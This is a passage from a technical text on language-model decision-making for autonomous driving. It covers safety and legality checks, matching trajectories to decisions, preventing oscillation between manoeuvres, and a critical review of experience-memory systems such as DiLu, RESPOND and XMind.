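A valid answer that arrives on time can still be dangerous. The world model in Reason–Imagine–Act is one kind of check, and an older kind uses the trajectory planner itself. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 choose the left, middle or right lane on a simulated motorway. A controller then looked for steering and acceleration that would keep the car in that lane and clear of other vehicles. If it found none, the software told GPT-4 and asked again.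 If no lane worked, the car kept its lane and braked at

(*v*² − *u*²) / (2(*d* − ε))

where *v* is its own speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, *d* the smallest gap the prediction allows and ε a margin. At 30 metres a second behind a vehicle doing 20, with a gap of 50 metres and a margin of 5, that is 5.6 metres per second squared. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores the car behind. They argue that their car usually drives faster than the others.

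Passing the check guarantees that a safe manoeuvre exists for the next few steps, provided that the car responds exactly as the controller assumes and other vehicles stay within their predicted ranges. The printed formula guarantees less, because it covers only vehicles in the chosen lane. During a change to the left, it omits the lorry in the lane the car is still in. It also requires a minimum distance only from the two ends of each predicted range. If another car could be anywhere between 50 and 70 metres ahead and the minimum distance is 5 metres, a planned position at 60 metres passes, even though the other car may be exactly there.

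The system had no collisions in five runs of 300 control steps each, while an earlier language-model driver crashed in four of its five runs. With only five runs, the system's true crash rate could still be as high as 45% of runs, at 95% confidence.

### Looking up the law

A controller that checks only distances can approve an illegal turn. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveReg, which checks each possible action against local traffic law. A vision-language model describes the scene and writes a search query. The software finds the closest paragraphs in the city's laws and driving manuals, then the closest sentences within them. GPT-4o reads those sentences and marks each action as legal or illegal and as safe or unsafe. The system keeps only actions that are both legal and safe. In one example, it rejects a right turn at a red light because the car is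 in Singapore, though the same turn is often legal in the United States.

On difficult written scenarios, GPT-4o alone judged legality correctly for 86% of actions. It reached 95% with the retrieved rules, and the complete system reached 99%. On real scenes from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore, the system scored 91% to 95%, compared with 84% to 91% for GPT-4o alone. Even at 95%, one judgement in 20 is wrong, and the figure doesn't distinguish illegal actions that the system approved from legal ones it rejected.

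DriveReg therefore guarantees nothing about a particular action, because it relies on a correct scene description, on a search that finds every relevant rule, and on GPT-4o applying the rules properly. Cai and colleagues report that some errors began with the model misreading the images, such as taking a solid lane line for a broken one. The list of actions also has no "stop", and if none of the listed actions passes, the system has nothing to return and would again need a fallback.

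GPT-4o took about two seconds when it wrote out its reasoning and one second when it gave only labels. These times appear to exclude the scene description and the search. In the Los Angeles road test, a human drove while the system ran without controlling the car.

### Holding the trajectory to the decision

Checking a decision doesn't help if the car then does something else, which happens often with vision-language-action models. Zhang and colleagues found that MindDrive's planned trajectory contradicted its speed decision in 83.5% of frames. In one scene, its speed decision was slow or moderate, but its trajectory accelerated and the car hit a pedestrian.

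Commit2Drive states one of four speed decisions together with a target, such as "stop within 16 metres". A fixed rule can read the decision back from any three-second trajectory:

- "stop" if the final speed is below 0.5 metres a second
- "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed changes by more than 1 metre a second
- "keep" otherwise

For each training scene, Zhang and colleagues also generated trajectories for the decisions the driver didn't take, and dropped any that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. At 10 metres a second, for example, this rules out "keep" if a red light's stop line is within 35 metres. When a scene has several correct trajectories, only the decision determines which one the model should produce.

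The mismatch fell to 1.8% of frames on ten test routes. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision on the model, the trajectory followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. But they describe this consistency as "learned and not guaranteed". Their rule could reject a mismatched trajectory while the car is driving, although they didn't test it that way.

The car's actual movement still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the system makes a new plan at every step and may replace the old one before carrying it out. The method also covers only speed, so it can't catch an unannounced lane change. If the decision is wrong, a trajectory that follows it will be wrong too. In the frames from recorded drives where MindDrive's decision and trajectory disagreed, the decision was wrong 71% of the time and the trajectory only 13%.

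The planner accepts a decision from any source, so ordinary rules can issue one directly, such as "stop" when a collision is close. Using rules this way cut the decision step from 35.5 to 5.4 milliseconds, but the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.09 to 51.57.

The comparison is harder for models that write free text instead of a fixed decision. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) hand-labelled 100 cases in which the model's reasoning was sound. The trajectory was unsafe in 27% of the cases where it didn't match the reasoning and in 3% of those where it did. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but their automatic monitor raised frequent false alarms.

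### Failures and responses

Each check catches a different failure, so a decision layer needs several of them, along with a response for each.

| Failure | How it shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | the deadline passes | the fast planner drives on, then the fallback for the current manoeuvre takes over |
| Late answer | its scene is too old, or a condition such as the gap ahead no longer holds | discard it and query the current scene |
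| Answers out of order | a newer query already has an answer | ignore the older answer |
| Invalid answer | the parser can't match it to a permitted option | treat it as missing and don't guess |
| Unsafe template | the planner finds no safe trajectory, or a collision is close | reject it and use the fallback, or brake at once if a collision ahead is imminent |
| Illegal template | a coded rule or retrieved law forbids it | remove it and choose among the remaining options |
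| Trajectory contradicts decision | the decision read from the trajectory differs from the stated one | reject the trajectory and plan again |
| Wrong scene description | the answer looks normal, but another sensor disagrees | slow down if the traffic behind allows it, and check the scene again |
| Fallback leaves the car stuck | no progress for a set time | query the model again or call a remote operator |

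## Preventing oscillation between decisions

A car can drive badly even if the model gives a valid, safe and punctual answer every second, because checks on single answers ignore whether each decision is consistent with the last. Suppose the car has slowed to 80 km/h behind the lorry and the left lane is free. The model answers "lane changing left". A lane change takes about four seconds, but two seconds in, with the car roughly halfway across, the model answers "maintain speed", and the car steers back into its lane. Two seconds later, the model answers "lane changing left" again.

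Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they are an oscillation, which is repeated switching between templates without a change in traffic that justifies it. If a motorcycle had appeared in the left lane during the first attempt, going back would have been correct and wouldn't count as oscillation.

### Why decisions flip

Following a lorry and overtaking it are often about equally good, so a very small change in the scene can reverse their ranking. Random sampling can also reverse it, even if the scene stays the same. *Sustained Heterogeneity*, a 2026 simulation of traffic driven by language models, notes that the random draw can turn a speed increase into a decrease. Of its 39,600 decisions, 53% were to adjust speed, and about 31% of those were to slow down. Some cars presumably had good reason to slow down, so the 31% doesn't show how often sampling turned an increase into a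 decrease.

Noisy input has the same effect. If the model treats a 40-metre gap as just enough room, readings of 39, 41 and 39 metres could make a steady gap appear too short, then long enough, then too short again.

The model may also have no record of what it decided a second ago. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia et al., 2025) describes this problem in trajectory planners that don't use a language model. These planners propose several paths from the current camera images and choose the one with the highest score. When two paths score almost the same, the choice can jump between them from one frame to the next. Similarly, if a language model receives only the current scene while the car is halfway across a lane line, nothing in its prompt indicates that the car is there on purpose.

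### Counting switches, reversals and aborted lane changes

The simplest measure is the number of template switches per minute, but ordinary overtaking already contains several. Two other counts are more specific. A reversal is a return to the template the car has just abandoned, within three seconds, say. An aborted lane change is one that ends with the car back in its original lane. Here are two invented logs of 12 decisions, made one second apart:

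| Decisions | Switches | Reversals within 3 s | Aborted lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep, left × 4, keep × 2, right × 4, keep | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| keep, left × 2, keep × 2, left × 2, keep × 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The rate at which a car switches decisions is not enough to identify oscillation. Two cars can both switch 20 times a minute when one overtakes and returns to its lane while the other tries to overtake twice and gives up both times. Even the reversals need to be checked against the traffic, because a new vehicle in the left lane could justify one.

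Published tests mostly measure oscillation indirectly. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* reports the average number of lane changes per run, which does not distinguish weaving back and forth from overtaking for good reason. Sun and colleagues count high-jerk events, or abrupt changes in acceleration. But Traffic Manager alone had 182 of these per route, more than any of the three systems with a language model, so jerk is a poor measure of how often decisions change.

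*PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It changed the navigation command in 395 recorded scenes where a car was already moving sideways, then checked whether the planned path continued the manoeuvre safely. The 23 driving models tested succeeded in 85.5% of cases on average, and the success rate was 7.8 percentage points lower in dense traffic than in light traffic.

Some of these models may have seemed steady, continuing the manoeuvre, simply because they ignored the command. They almost never moved into a free adjacent lane when a new command called for it (0.45% of cases). The model that responded to lane commands most often, in 8.7% of cases, had the lowest score for continuing, 31.6%. The models also planned a single four-second path for each command, so the test can't show whether a car would keep switching between manoeuvres over successive decisions.

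### What the buffer should hold

A buffer of recent decisions lets the model continue what the car is already doing when the options are about equally good. *Drive Like a Human* (2023) gives an early example with GPT-3.5. The model had decided to accelerate to close a long gap. At the next step, both holding speed and accelerating were safe, and it kept accelerating because that was "consistent with the previous decision".

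A buffer can instead hold recent traffic. The working memory in *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains a few recent frames with the car's position, speed, acceleration and lane, and the vehicles around it. A model could infer from these that the car is drifting left, but the frames don't record a decision to move left. Raw frames may also be hard to use. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026), a language model given its recent frames failed all 20 hazard cases in a task that required history, although a scripted program could solve the task.

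It therefore seems better to state the commitment outright. For the lorry, the buffer might contain:

```
{
  "current": "lane changing left",
  "started": "2 seconds ago",
  "progress": "1.7 m of 3.5 m",
  "reason": "lorry ahead is slower, left lane is free",
  "abandon_if": "vehicle in left lane less than 3 s behind"
}
```

Software can fill in the first three fields from its own log. The last field gives the model a concrete test for abandoning its earlier decision, so that it does so for a new vehicle but not for a slightly different reading of the same scene. A bare list of past decisions could make oscillation worse, because language models tend to continue patterns. After a log that reads "left, keep, left, keep", the model may choose "left" again.

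The claim that a buffer reduces oscillation in a language-model driver is based mostly on what buffers are designed to do. The tests of Reason–Imagine–Act didn't measure the buffer's effect separately, and the GPT-3.5 case is a single example.

The evidence is better for trajectory planners. Song and colleagues measure how far each candidate path is from the previous plan, using the largest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other. If the previous plan curved into the left lane, a candidate that also curves left might be 0.4 metres away and a straight one 3.5 metres. Their system picks the closest candidate, combines it with information from earlier plans, and generates a new set of paths to choose from.

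A further test measured how far successive plans disagreed over the period both covered. On 17 recorded scenes with turns, the disagreement over six seconds was 0.97 metres, or 33%, lower than with an earlier planner, and the collision rate was 26% lower. The system's perception was also trained to cope with noise, so the path matching may not account for all of the improvement.

### Removing short-term memory from a merging test

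*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested the effect of short-term memory by removing one element of the prompt at a time. In the simulation, two cars approach a merge point. Neither has priority or can steer, so which one goes first depends on how each speeds up or slows down.

Separate copies of the same model, either OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drove the two cars. Once a second, each copy chose whether to merge first or yield and wrote an acceleration plan for the next four seconds. The car carried out the first second of the plan. The next prompt included the remaining three seconds, along with the car's own accelerations and the other car's speeds over the previous two seconds.

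The table gives the full prompt and four of the seven removals. "Both adjust" is the share of collision-free runs in which both cars changed speed substantially.

| Removed from the prompt | Collisions, o3 | Collisions, Gemini | Both adjust, o3 | Both adjust, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 25.5% | 94.5% | 42.7% |
| recent history | 2.7% | 38.2% | 95.3% | 76.5% |
| previous plan | 2.7% | 16.4% | 100% | 47.8% |
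| instruction to reassess | 0.9% | 27.3% | 96.3% | 52.5% |
| choice to merge first or yield | 0.9% | 38.2% | 99.1% | 52.9% |

Both models collided more often when the history was removed, but the evidence is weak. The collision rate rose from zero to 2.73% for o3 and from 25.5% to 38.2% for Gemini. The paper reports 110 runs for the full prompt and 55 for each removal, but 2.73% of 55 is one and a half collisions, whereas 2.73% of 110 is three, so some removals may have had 110 runs. With either number, o3 had very few collisions. A difference as large as Gemini's would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the removal had 55 runs and 4% if it had 110.

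Removing the previous plan had opposite effects on the two collision rates, and these differences could easily be due to chance too. The effect on how the cars moved is more relevant to oscillation. Human drivers in this task tend to hold one acceleration for a while before changing to another. Gemini did the same with the full prompt but not when its previous plan was removed, which suggests that the plan steadied its control. o3 followed the human pattern with or without the plan.

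The previous plan also seems to have made o3 less responsive. At the same projected gap, human drivers are less likely to merge first when they have a speed advantage. o3 showed no clear sign of this tendency with the full prompt, but it did when the previous plan was removed from the prompt. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that sticking to a plan can make a model give too much weight to fixed cues and too little to changing ones.

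The reported results don't include how often a driver switched between merging first and yielding, although that choice was part of the answer format. The test therefore shows that short-term memory can change how a model drives, but not that it reduces switching. Because the test had no steering, it also provides no evidence about abandoned lane changes.

### A penalty for switching

A buffer only gives the model information, which it may ignore. Software can also make switching explicitly costly. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, do this in a system for junctions without traffic lights. Their software gives each of five manoeuvres a utility *V*, based on the route, safety and efficiency. It then lowers the utility of every manoeuvre except the previous one:

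*U*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ − λ · 1(*i* ≠ previous)

The term 1(…) equals 1 if manoeuvre *i* differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise. The software turns the results into probabilities with the formula given earlier for tokens, at a temperature of 1.

Suppose keeping the lane has a utility of 1.0, changing left has 1.1, and the software draws at random from these probabilities. Without a penalty, it keeps the lane 48% of the time and changes left 52% of the time, whatever it did before. About half of all decisions therefore differ from the one before. With λ = 1.5, the chances are:

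| Previous decision | Utility of keeping | Utility of changing left | Chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep lane | 1.0 | 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4 | 20% (52% without penalty) |
| change left | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 | 17% (48% without penalty) |

In the long run, about 18% of decisions are switches. At one decision a second, that is about 11 switches a minute instead of 30, which is still far too many for a real car. Reducing this to one switch a minute would require a penalty of about 4.1.

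Most of this switching comes from the random draw, which a car doesn't need. If the software always takes the manoeuvre with the highest utility, a new manoeuvre has to beat the current one by more than the penalty λ, so small errors in the utilities don't change the decision.

Dong and colleagues also add a bonus to a manoeuvre if the car chose it before in a similar scene. The size of the bonus depends on how similar the closest such scene is to the current one. This could help a car that has been steady so far, but probably not one that is already oscillating. If the car chose "left" one second ago and "keep" two seconds ago in nearly the same traffic, both get nearly the full bonus, so it barely affects the choice between them.

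The penalty in this system doesn't constrain the final decision either, because a Llama 3 model makes that decision after receiving the probabilities, the scene and the passenger's wishes. In the paper's sample prompt, slowing down has a probability of 0.48 and speeding up 0.32, but the passenger is in a hurry. The model could choose to speed up regardless of the size of the penalty. To constrain the decision, the software could apply the penalty to the language model's own scores for the template names just before picking one.

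Dong and colleagues don't give a value for λ, count decision switches or test the system without the penalty, so reduced oscillation is again only the intended effect. They tested the whole system in a driving simulator, where it turned left across the path of a human driver in 30 runs at each starting speed. At medium and high speeds, it resolved the conflict about 35% faster than a car-following model and 10% faster than a model based on game theory.

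The language model took 3.88 seconds per answer on average. If it answers one query at a time, it can't switch decisions more than about 15 times a minute, even without a penalty. A faster model would have more opportunities to switch.

### A minimum holding time

The software can also block any change for a fixed period after a switch. With the same near-tie and a four-second hold, it blocks switching at the next three decisions and then takes two more decisions, on average, to switch. The result is one switch every five seconds, or 12 a minute, about the same rate as with a penalty of 1.5.

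But the hold protects a lane change much better than the penalty does. A four-second lane change succeeds only if the model repeats its choice at the next three decisions. The chance of that is about one in eight with no remedy and about 55% with the penalty, while the hold guarantees it. The hold differs from the expiry times that Qiu and Schotten give their decisions, which limit how long a decision may last.

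In *ASSCG*, the timing of queries to the slow model mattered more than their frequency. The driving score was 65.00 when the system queried the model at every frame and 64.27 with a fixed hold that reused each answer for five frames, or half a second. When a learned network decided when to query again, the average interval was almost the same, at 5.26 frames, but the score was 67.28, or 66.71 without the option to discard bad guidance. The comparison with holding template decisions is indirect, because the slow model supplies internal numbers rather than templates.

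### Exempting emergencies

A remedy that suppresses pointless switches will also delay necessary ones. Suppose a car ahead brakes hard, and the utility of braking rises to 2 points above that of the current manoeuvre. If the software draws its choice at random, the probability of switching at each decision is 88% without a switching penalty, 62% with a penalty of 1.5, and 11% with a penalty of 4.1. With the largest penalty, the software takes about nine seconds on average to switch. A four-second hold could block braking for three decisions in a row.

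Emergency braking therefore has to bypass all of these remedies, much as the hard rules in Reason–Imagine–Act override the language model. Dong and colleagues' formula has no such exception, so it penalizes a switch to "slow down" as much as any other. Setting λ to zero whenever the time to collision falls below a limit would fix this.

Abandoning a manoeuvre isn't always the safe choice in an emergency. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a car has begun to turn left when it receives a command to turn right, and obeying would take it towards a pedestrian. A car that is mostly in the left lane may be safer finishing the lane change than returning to a gap that has closed. The emergency exemption should lift the restriction on switching and leave the choice of manoeuvre to the safety check.

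The exemption can itself cause oscillation if the time to collision hovers around the limit. With a limit of 2 seconds, readings of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.1 would turn it off, on and off again. Using two limits avoids this. For example, the exemption could start below 2 seconds and end only above 3.

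## Whether memory makes driving safer

The recent-decision buffer covers a few seconds of the current drive. An experience memory keeps cases from earlier drives, each with a situation, an action and an outcome, and adds those similar to the current situation to the prompt. If the car once pulled out in front of a fast motorcycle and crashed, the stored case should stop the model from doing it again. The language model doesn't change, so developers can read, correct or delete what the system has learned.

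### DiLu: matching scenes by their text

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that later systems build on. Each memory pairs a written description of a scene with the reasoning that led to a good decision. Software converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Before each decision, it converts a description of the current scene in the same way, finds the memories with the closest vectors and copies them into the prompt as worked examples. GPT-3.5 then chooses whether to accelerate, maintain speed, decelerate, or change lanes to the left or right.

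The memory starts with five cases that people wrote. After a drive without a crash, the software saves a few key moments. After a crash, GPT-4 reads the scene and the original reasoning, looks for the mistake, and writes a corrected decision to the memory.

Drives got longer as the memory grew. With 40 memories and five examples in the prompt, DiLu completed almost all its 30-second drives in HighwayEnv. The median drive lasted 27 seconds with three examples and 25 seconds with one. Each setting had only ten runs. In a separate comparison on four lanes, DiLu succeeded in 70% of runs, about the same as a system that had learned by trial and error over 600,000 episodes. In denser traffic on five lanes, DiLu's success rate fell to 35%. Wen and colleagues describe ten test scenarios per setting, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 35%, so the number of runs is unclear. Each decision took 5 to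 10 seconds.

In 2024, *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* applied the idea in the CARLA simulator with a system called LeapAD. The system trained a small 1.8-billion-parameter model on GPT-4 outputs stored in its growing memory.

A weakness of matching by text is that similar sentences can call for different decisions, as with "the left lane is free" and "the left lane is free except for a motorcycle 10 metres behind".

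### RESPOND: matching scenes by risk

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RESPOND*, replaced the text with a grid of three lanes and five segments from front to rear. Each cell holds a risk level from 0 (safe) to 3 (critical). In this invented example, the car is in the rightmost lane, a lorry is close in front and a motorcycle is coming up on the left:

| | Left lane | Own lane | Right of the road |
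|---|---|---|---|
| far ahead | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ahead | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| alongside | 0 | own car | 1 |
| behind | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| far behind | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1s on the right mark the road edge. The 2 in the left column would be a 0 without the motorcycle, so the two scenes can no longer be mistaken for each other.

If a dangerous scene matches a grid in RESPOND's memory in all 15 cells, the car repeats the stored action without querying the language model. Exact matches will be rare, because 15 cells with four levels each allow 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, different grids, so RESPOND also stores partial patterns. These suggest a lane change when there is danger in front, whatever the other cells contain, and rule out a change to the left when there is danger on the left. After a crash during a lane change, RESPOND stores a warning for that side and a mirrored one for the other.

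The language model was GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4o to analyse crashes. These are the success rates with each part of the memory:

| HighwayEnv setting | No memory | Exact grids only | Exact grids and partial patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 lanes, density 3.0 | 35% | 50% | 70% |

The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind these rates. All nine rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs each. With 20 runs each, a difference at least as large as the rise from 35% to 70% in the densest traffic would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

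RESPOND reached its 100% after six collisions. The paper says DiLu needed about 40, which would make RESPOND almost seven times as efficient. But in the DiLu paper, 40 is the number of stored memories. Some of those came from successful drives and others were written by people, so the real ratio is probably smaller.

RESPOND also succeeded less often when it drove faster. It succeeded in every run at an average speed of 16.9 metres a second. After a person had coached it over 20 decisions to drive in a sportier style, it averaged 19.4 metres a second and succeeded in 80% of runs.

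RESPOND's test on real traffic provides little evidence about memory, because the system made its decisions without relying on matching memories. Experts compared these decisions with those of human drivers in 53 lane changes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and judged RESPOND's decision safer in 45 of them. But the selection of scenes favoured RESPOND. In each scene, the human's lane change had left the car behind less than four seconds from a collision, so almost any other decision looks better.

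### XMind: a second look when a stored case disagrees

A crash record shows that one action failed, but not which other action would have worked. In XMind, published in November 2026, Guo and colleagues find out by returning the simulator to a critical moment and trying every available action.

After a crash, XMind looks for the last moment when the car could still have avoided it. It copies the state of the simulator, carries out one action, and lets a simple driving rule finish a four-second rollout. It repeats this with two driving rules in each of four versions of the traffic, one unchanged and three in which the surrounding vehicles move differently. An action fails in a version if both rules end in a collision. XMind labels the action recoverable if it fails in none of the four versions, uncertain if it fails in one, and dangerous if it fails in two or more.

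Among the recoverable actions, it prefers the one with the highest value of *p* − 0.5*r*, where *p* measures progress and *r* measures risk. With invented numbers, a stored case might look like this:

| Action | Versions survived | *q* | Label | *p* | *r* | *p* − 0.5*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| change left | 4 of 4 | 0 | recoverable | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| slower | 4 of 4 | 0 | recoverable | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
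| change right | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | uncertain | | | |
| keep speed | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | dangerous | | | |
| faster | 0 of 4 | 1 | dangerous | | | |

The preferred action is "change left", even though slowing down carries less risk. XMind keeps a case only if it contains both a recoverable and a dangerous action, because otherwise the choice of action made no clear difference.

On the road, the language model first decides from the recent frames alone. If a nearby vehicle poses enough risk, the software looks for a stored case with a similar risk layout and description. If the preferred action in that case differs from the model's decision, the model receives the evidence from the case and decides again. The original decision stands if the two match or if there is no suitable case.

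In one example, the model first chose to slow down behind a risky vehicle. It switched to "change right" because, in a case stored in its memory, changing right had avoided a collision in all four versions of the traffic, while every other action had led to one. That case came from a different scene, so the model still had to judge from the current traffic whether the right lane was free.

### What XMind's scores rest on

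All the tests used GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than those in DiLu and RESPOND. In the densest setting, five lanes at density 3.0, XMind's success rate rose with each type of memory:

| Version | Success | Average decisions completed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| current frame only | 50.0% | 17.03 |
| recent frames | 66.7% | 21.40 |
| recent frames and cases, matched by text | 73.3% | 23.03 |
| recent frames and cases, matched by risk | 80.0% | 24.83 |
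| full system, but with preferred actions the model wrote itself | 78.9% | 24.54 |
| full system | 83.3% | 25.90 |
| full system, with cases from the same setting | 90.0% | 27.37 |

Guo and colleagues describe running each setting 90 times, in three rounds of 30. But 18 of the 19 success rates in this test and their main comparison are multiples of 1/30. If each rate came from 90 runs, only about a third should be, so many of the rates may come from just 30 runs.

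How much these results can show depends on the number of runs. The stored cases account for the rise from 66.7% to 83.3%. If the two versions were equally good, a difference that large would arise about 2% of the time with 90 runs each, but about 23% of the time with 30. The rise from 50.0% to 83.3% is fairly solid with either number of runs.

The test of buffer length gives even weaker evidence. With the stored cases switched on, XMind succeeded in 11 of 15 runs (73.3%) when it had only the current frame and in 12 of 15 (80.0%) with either three or five frames, a difference of one run. Each run used a different seed, which fixed the traffic's starting conditions.

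XMind also drove slowly. The next table gives the success rate and average speed of XMind and three other memory-based systems, all running on GPT-6 Astra. KoMA normally coordinates several cars, but here it drove one.

| Setting | XMind | RESPOND | DiLu | KoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.5 | 93.3%, 10.7 m/s | 86.7%, 12.3 m/s | 70.0%, 13.0 m/s | 73.3%, 13.8 m/s |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 90.0%, 11.7 m/s | 83.3%, 12.9 m/s | 73.3%, 15.2 m/s | 66.7%, 15.8 m/s |
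| 5 lanes, density 3.0 | 83.3%, 11.0 m/s | 76.7%, 10.6 m/s | 46.7%, 13.3 m/s | 60.0%, 14.9 m/s |

In every setting, the two slower systems had the two highest success rates. XMind's speed of about 11 metres a second is roughly 40 km/h, which is very slow for a motorway. The link between low speed and success could arise partly because a car that crashes early has had less time to slow down. But success here means making 30 decisions without a collision, regardless of distance, and the results for the separate parts don't include speeds. The memory may therefore have helped mainly by making the model drive more slowly.

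On recorded traffic, the stored cases made little difference. Guo and colleagues compared the peak risk after the model's decision with the peak risk after the human's, in moments of hard braking and cutting in. Without stored cases, the model's decisions lowered peak risk by 1.7%, 7.4% and 2.0% on three sets of recordings. With 30 cases from the simulator, the reductions were 3.6%, 9.1% and 1.8%. They trace the slightly worse result on the third set to three changed decisions. They measured risk with the same kind of rollout that XMind uses to build its cases, which may bias the comparison in favour of using stored cases.

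### Replacing the memory with irrelevant text

Adding a memory to a prompt also lengthens the prompt, and length alone can change a model's decisions. In October 2026, Jia and Li published an evaluation that separates the effect of the memory's content from the effect of the added length. They used GPT-4o mini throughout and changed only what they added to the prompt. They tested every version on the same 100 merging scenes in HighwayEnv, with the model making one decision per second.

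One study tested its own rebuild of DiLu and a new design that stores each episode as a graph of vehicles, lanes and changes over time. Both learned from eight practice drives and then stopped learning. For comparison, other versions received either the last four frames or enough openly irrelevant filler text to match the graph memory's token count per decision. Another version received a 15-token sentence telling the model to drive defensively and to prefer slowing down when unsure.

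Jia and Li also measured how many runs were "safe and swift", meaning that they had no collision, didn't run out of time, and averaged at least 90% of the speed of the version without memory.

| Added to the prompt | Collision-free | Safe and swift | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.51 | 0.40 | 24.2 |
| graph memory | 0.66 | 0.45 | 23.2 |
| rebuilt DiLu memory | 0.67 | 0.67 | 25.6 |
| last four frames | 0.75 | 0.31 | 22.5 |
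| irrelevant filler | 0.80 | 0.29 | 22.3 |
| one cautionary sentence | 0.98 | | |
| (no language model: always slow down) | 0.98 | | 21.0 |

Irrelevant text prevented more collisions than either memory did, and the differences are unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.029 and 0.024). The first three rows alone are therefore not enough to conclude that memory prevents collisions. The irrelevant text seems to have worked by making the model brake earlier, since it raised the share of "slower" among the first few decisions from 33% to 45%.

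The cautionary sentence had the same effect but more extreme, and the model chose "slower" 99.9% of the time. Jia and Li's scripted policies show that avoiding collisions in this scene takes little skill. A program that always slows down avoids a collision in 98% of runs, while one that never changes speed or lane crashes every time.

The result depends on the filler. Four fillers scored between 0.59 and 0.80, and both memories scored within that range. The 0.80 filler was longer than the text the model received from the graph memory, because that memory uses some of its tokens in a separate step. A filler matched in length to that text scored 0.73. For one type of filler, deleting the note that the text was safe to ignore lowered the score by 0.24. The safer conclusion is that arbitrary text can change the collision rate as much as a memory does, not that filler is better.

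Counting progress moves the rebuilt DiLu memory into first place, at 0.67, and lowers the filler to 0.29. A car that always slows down averages 21.0 metres a second, below the required 21.8. On this measure, the DiLu memory did more than make the model drive more cautiously, at least with this set of practice drives.

### Ten sets of practice drives

Jia and Li then repeated the test with nine more sets of eight practice drives. The original set was the best of the ten for both memories. With the other nine, the collision-free rate was between 0.11 and 0.37 for the DiLu memory and between 0.08 and 0.48 for the graph memory. Without memory, the model's rate was 0.51.

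Each memory therefore did better than no memory with only one of the ten sets. If a memory were as likely to help as to harm, the chance of it helping with at most one set in ten would be (1 + 10) / 1,024, or about 1.1%. Averaged over the ten sets, adding either memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 0.20 (95% interval roughly 0.10 to 0.30).

The DiLu memory also loses its lead in safe and swift runs on the other nine sets. A run with a collision can't count as safe and swift, so the model with this memory could score at most 0.37 on those sets, below the 0.40 of the model without memory.

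More practice made the results steadier but not better. With 40 practice drives instead of eight, the DiLu memory scored 0.54 and 0.60 on two sets, and neither score was clearly different from the score without memory.

Condensing the practice drives into a list of at most eight rules gave inconsistent results. These rulebooks scored 0.97 or 0.98 on the first five sets, but 0.98, 0.33, 0.03, 0.78 and 0.23 on five more that Jia and Li had committed in advance to trying. The high scores came from rulebooks that made the model slow down almost all the time, and none of those runs counted as safe and swift.

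One reason for such swings may be that language models copy the cases they are given, including the mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AgentDriver, a language-model planner, on 2,000 recorded driving scenes. With a fixed memory of 180 cases, 40.5% of its trajectories came close enough to the human driver's. The rate fell to 32.5% when the system stored every new result, and rose to 50.9% when it stored only results close to the recorded human path. A car on the road has no such recording to check against. When a language model judged which results to store, the rate was 37.0%, lower than with the fixed memory.

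### A test that needs history

In the merging scenes, a single frame contains most of what the model needs. Jia and Li also built a test that requires information from earlier frames. The car follows another vehicle that either drives normally or taps its brakes twice and then brakes hard. Just before the hard braking, the two cases look the same in a single frame, so only the earlier taps indicate the danger. To succeed, the car must avoid a collision and reach a progress target, which rules out slowing down every time. A scripted program given the type of vehicle ahead passed every case.

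None of the designs solved any of the 20 dangerous cases. With one set of practice drives, the DiLu memory made the model drive aggressively, and it crashed in every dangerous case but passed every harmless one. With another set, the model drove so cautiously that it ran out of time in both kinds of case. The model with the recent frames had the necessary information, because both brake taps were in its prompt, but it responded with general caution. It never crashed in a dangerous case, but it never reached the target in one either, and it passed only 9 of the 20 harmless cases.

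This also happens outside driving. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that agents using software tools failed to act on a correct fact in their prompt in 45 to 53% of cases.

Training a model to use its notes may work better than adding them to the prompt. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write notes as it drives, such as which car reached a junction first. At all-way stops, where cars go in order of arrival, it answered 51.7% of questions about the scene correctly, compared with 35.3% for the same model trained in the same way without notes.

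The gain in driving was much smaller. The average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's fell from 1.95 to 1.87 metres, and the share of stops the car rolled through hardly changed (5.21% without notes, 5.26% with them). Better notes could help more. When Yan and colleagues gave an earlier version of the model reference notes instead of its own, its share of correct answers rose from 46.0% to 89.5% and its path error fell from 2.12 to 1.96 metres. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the notes prevent collisions.

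### Memory and decision frequency

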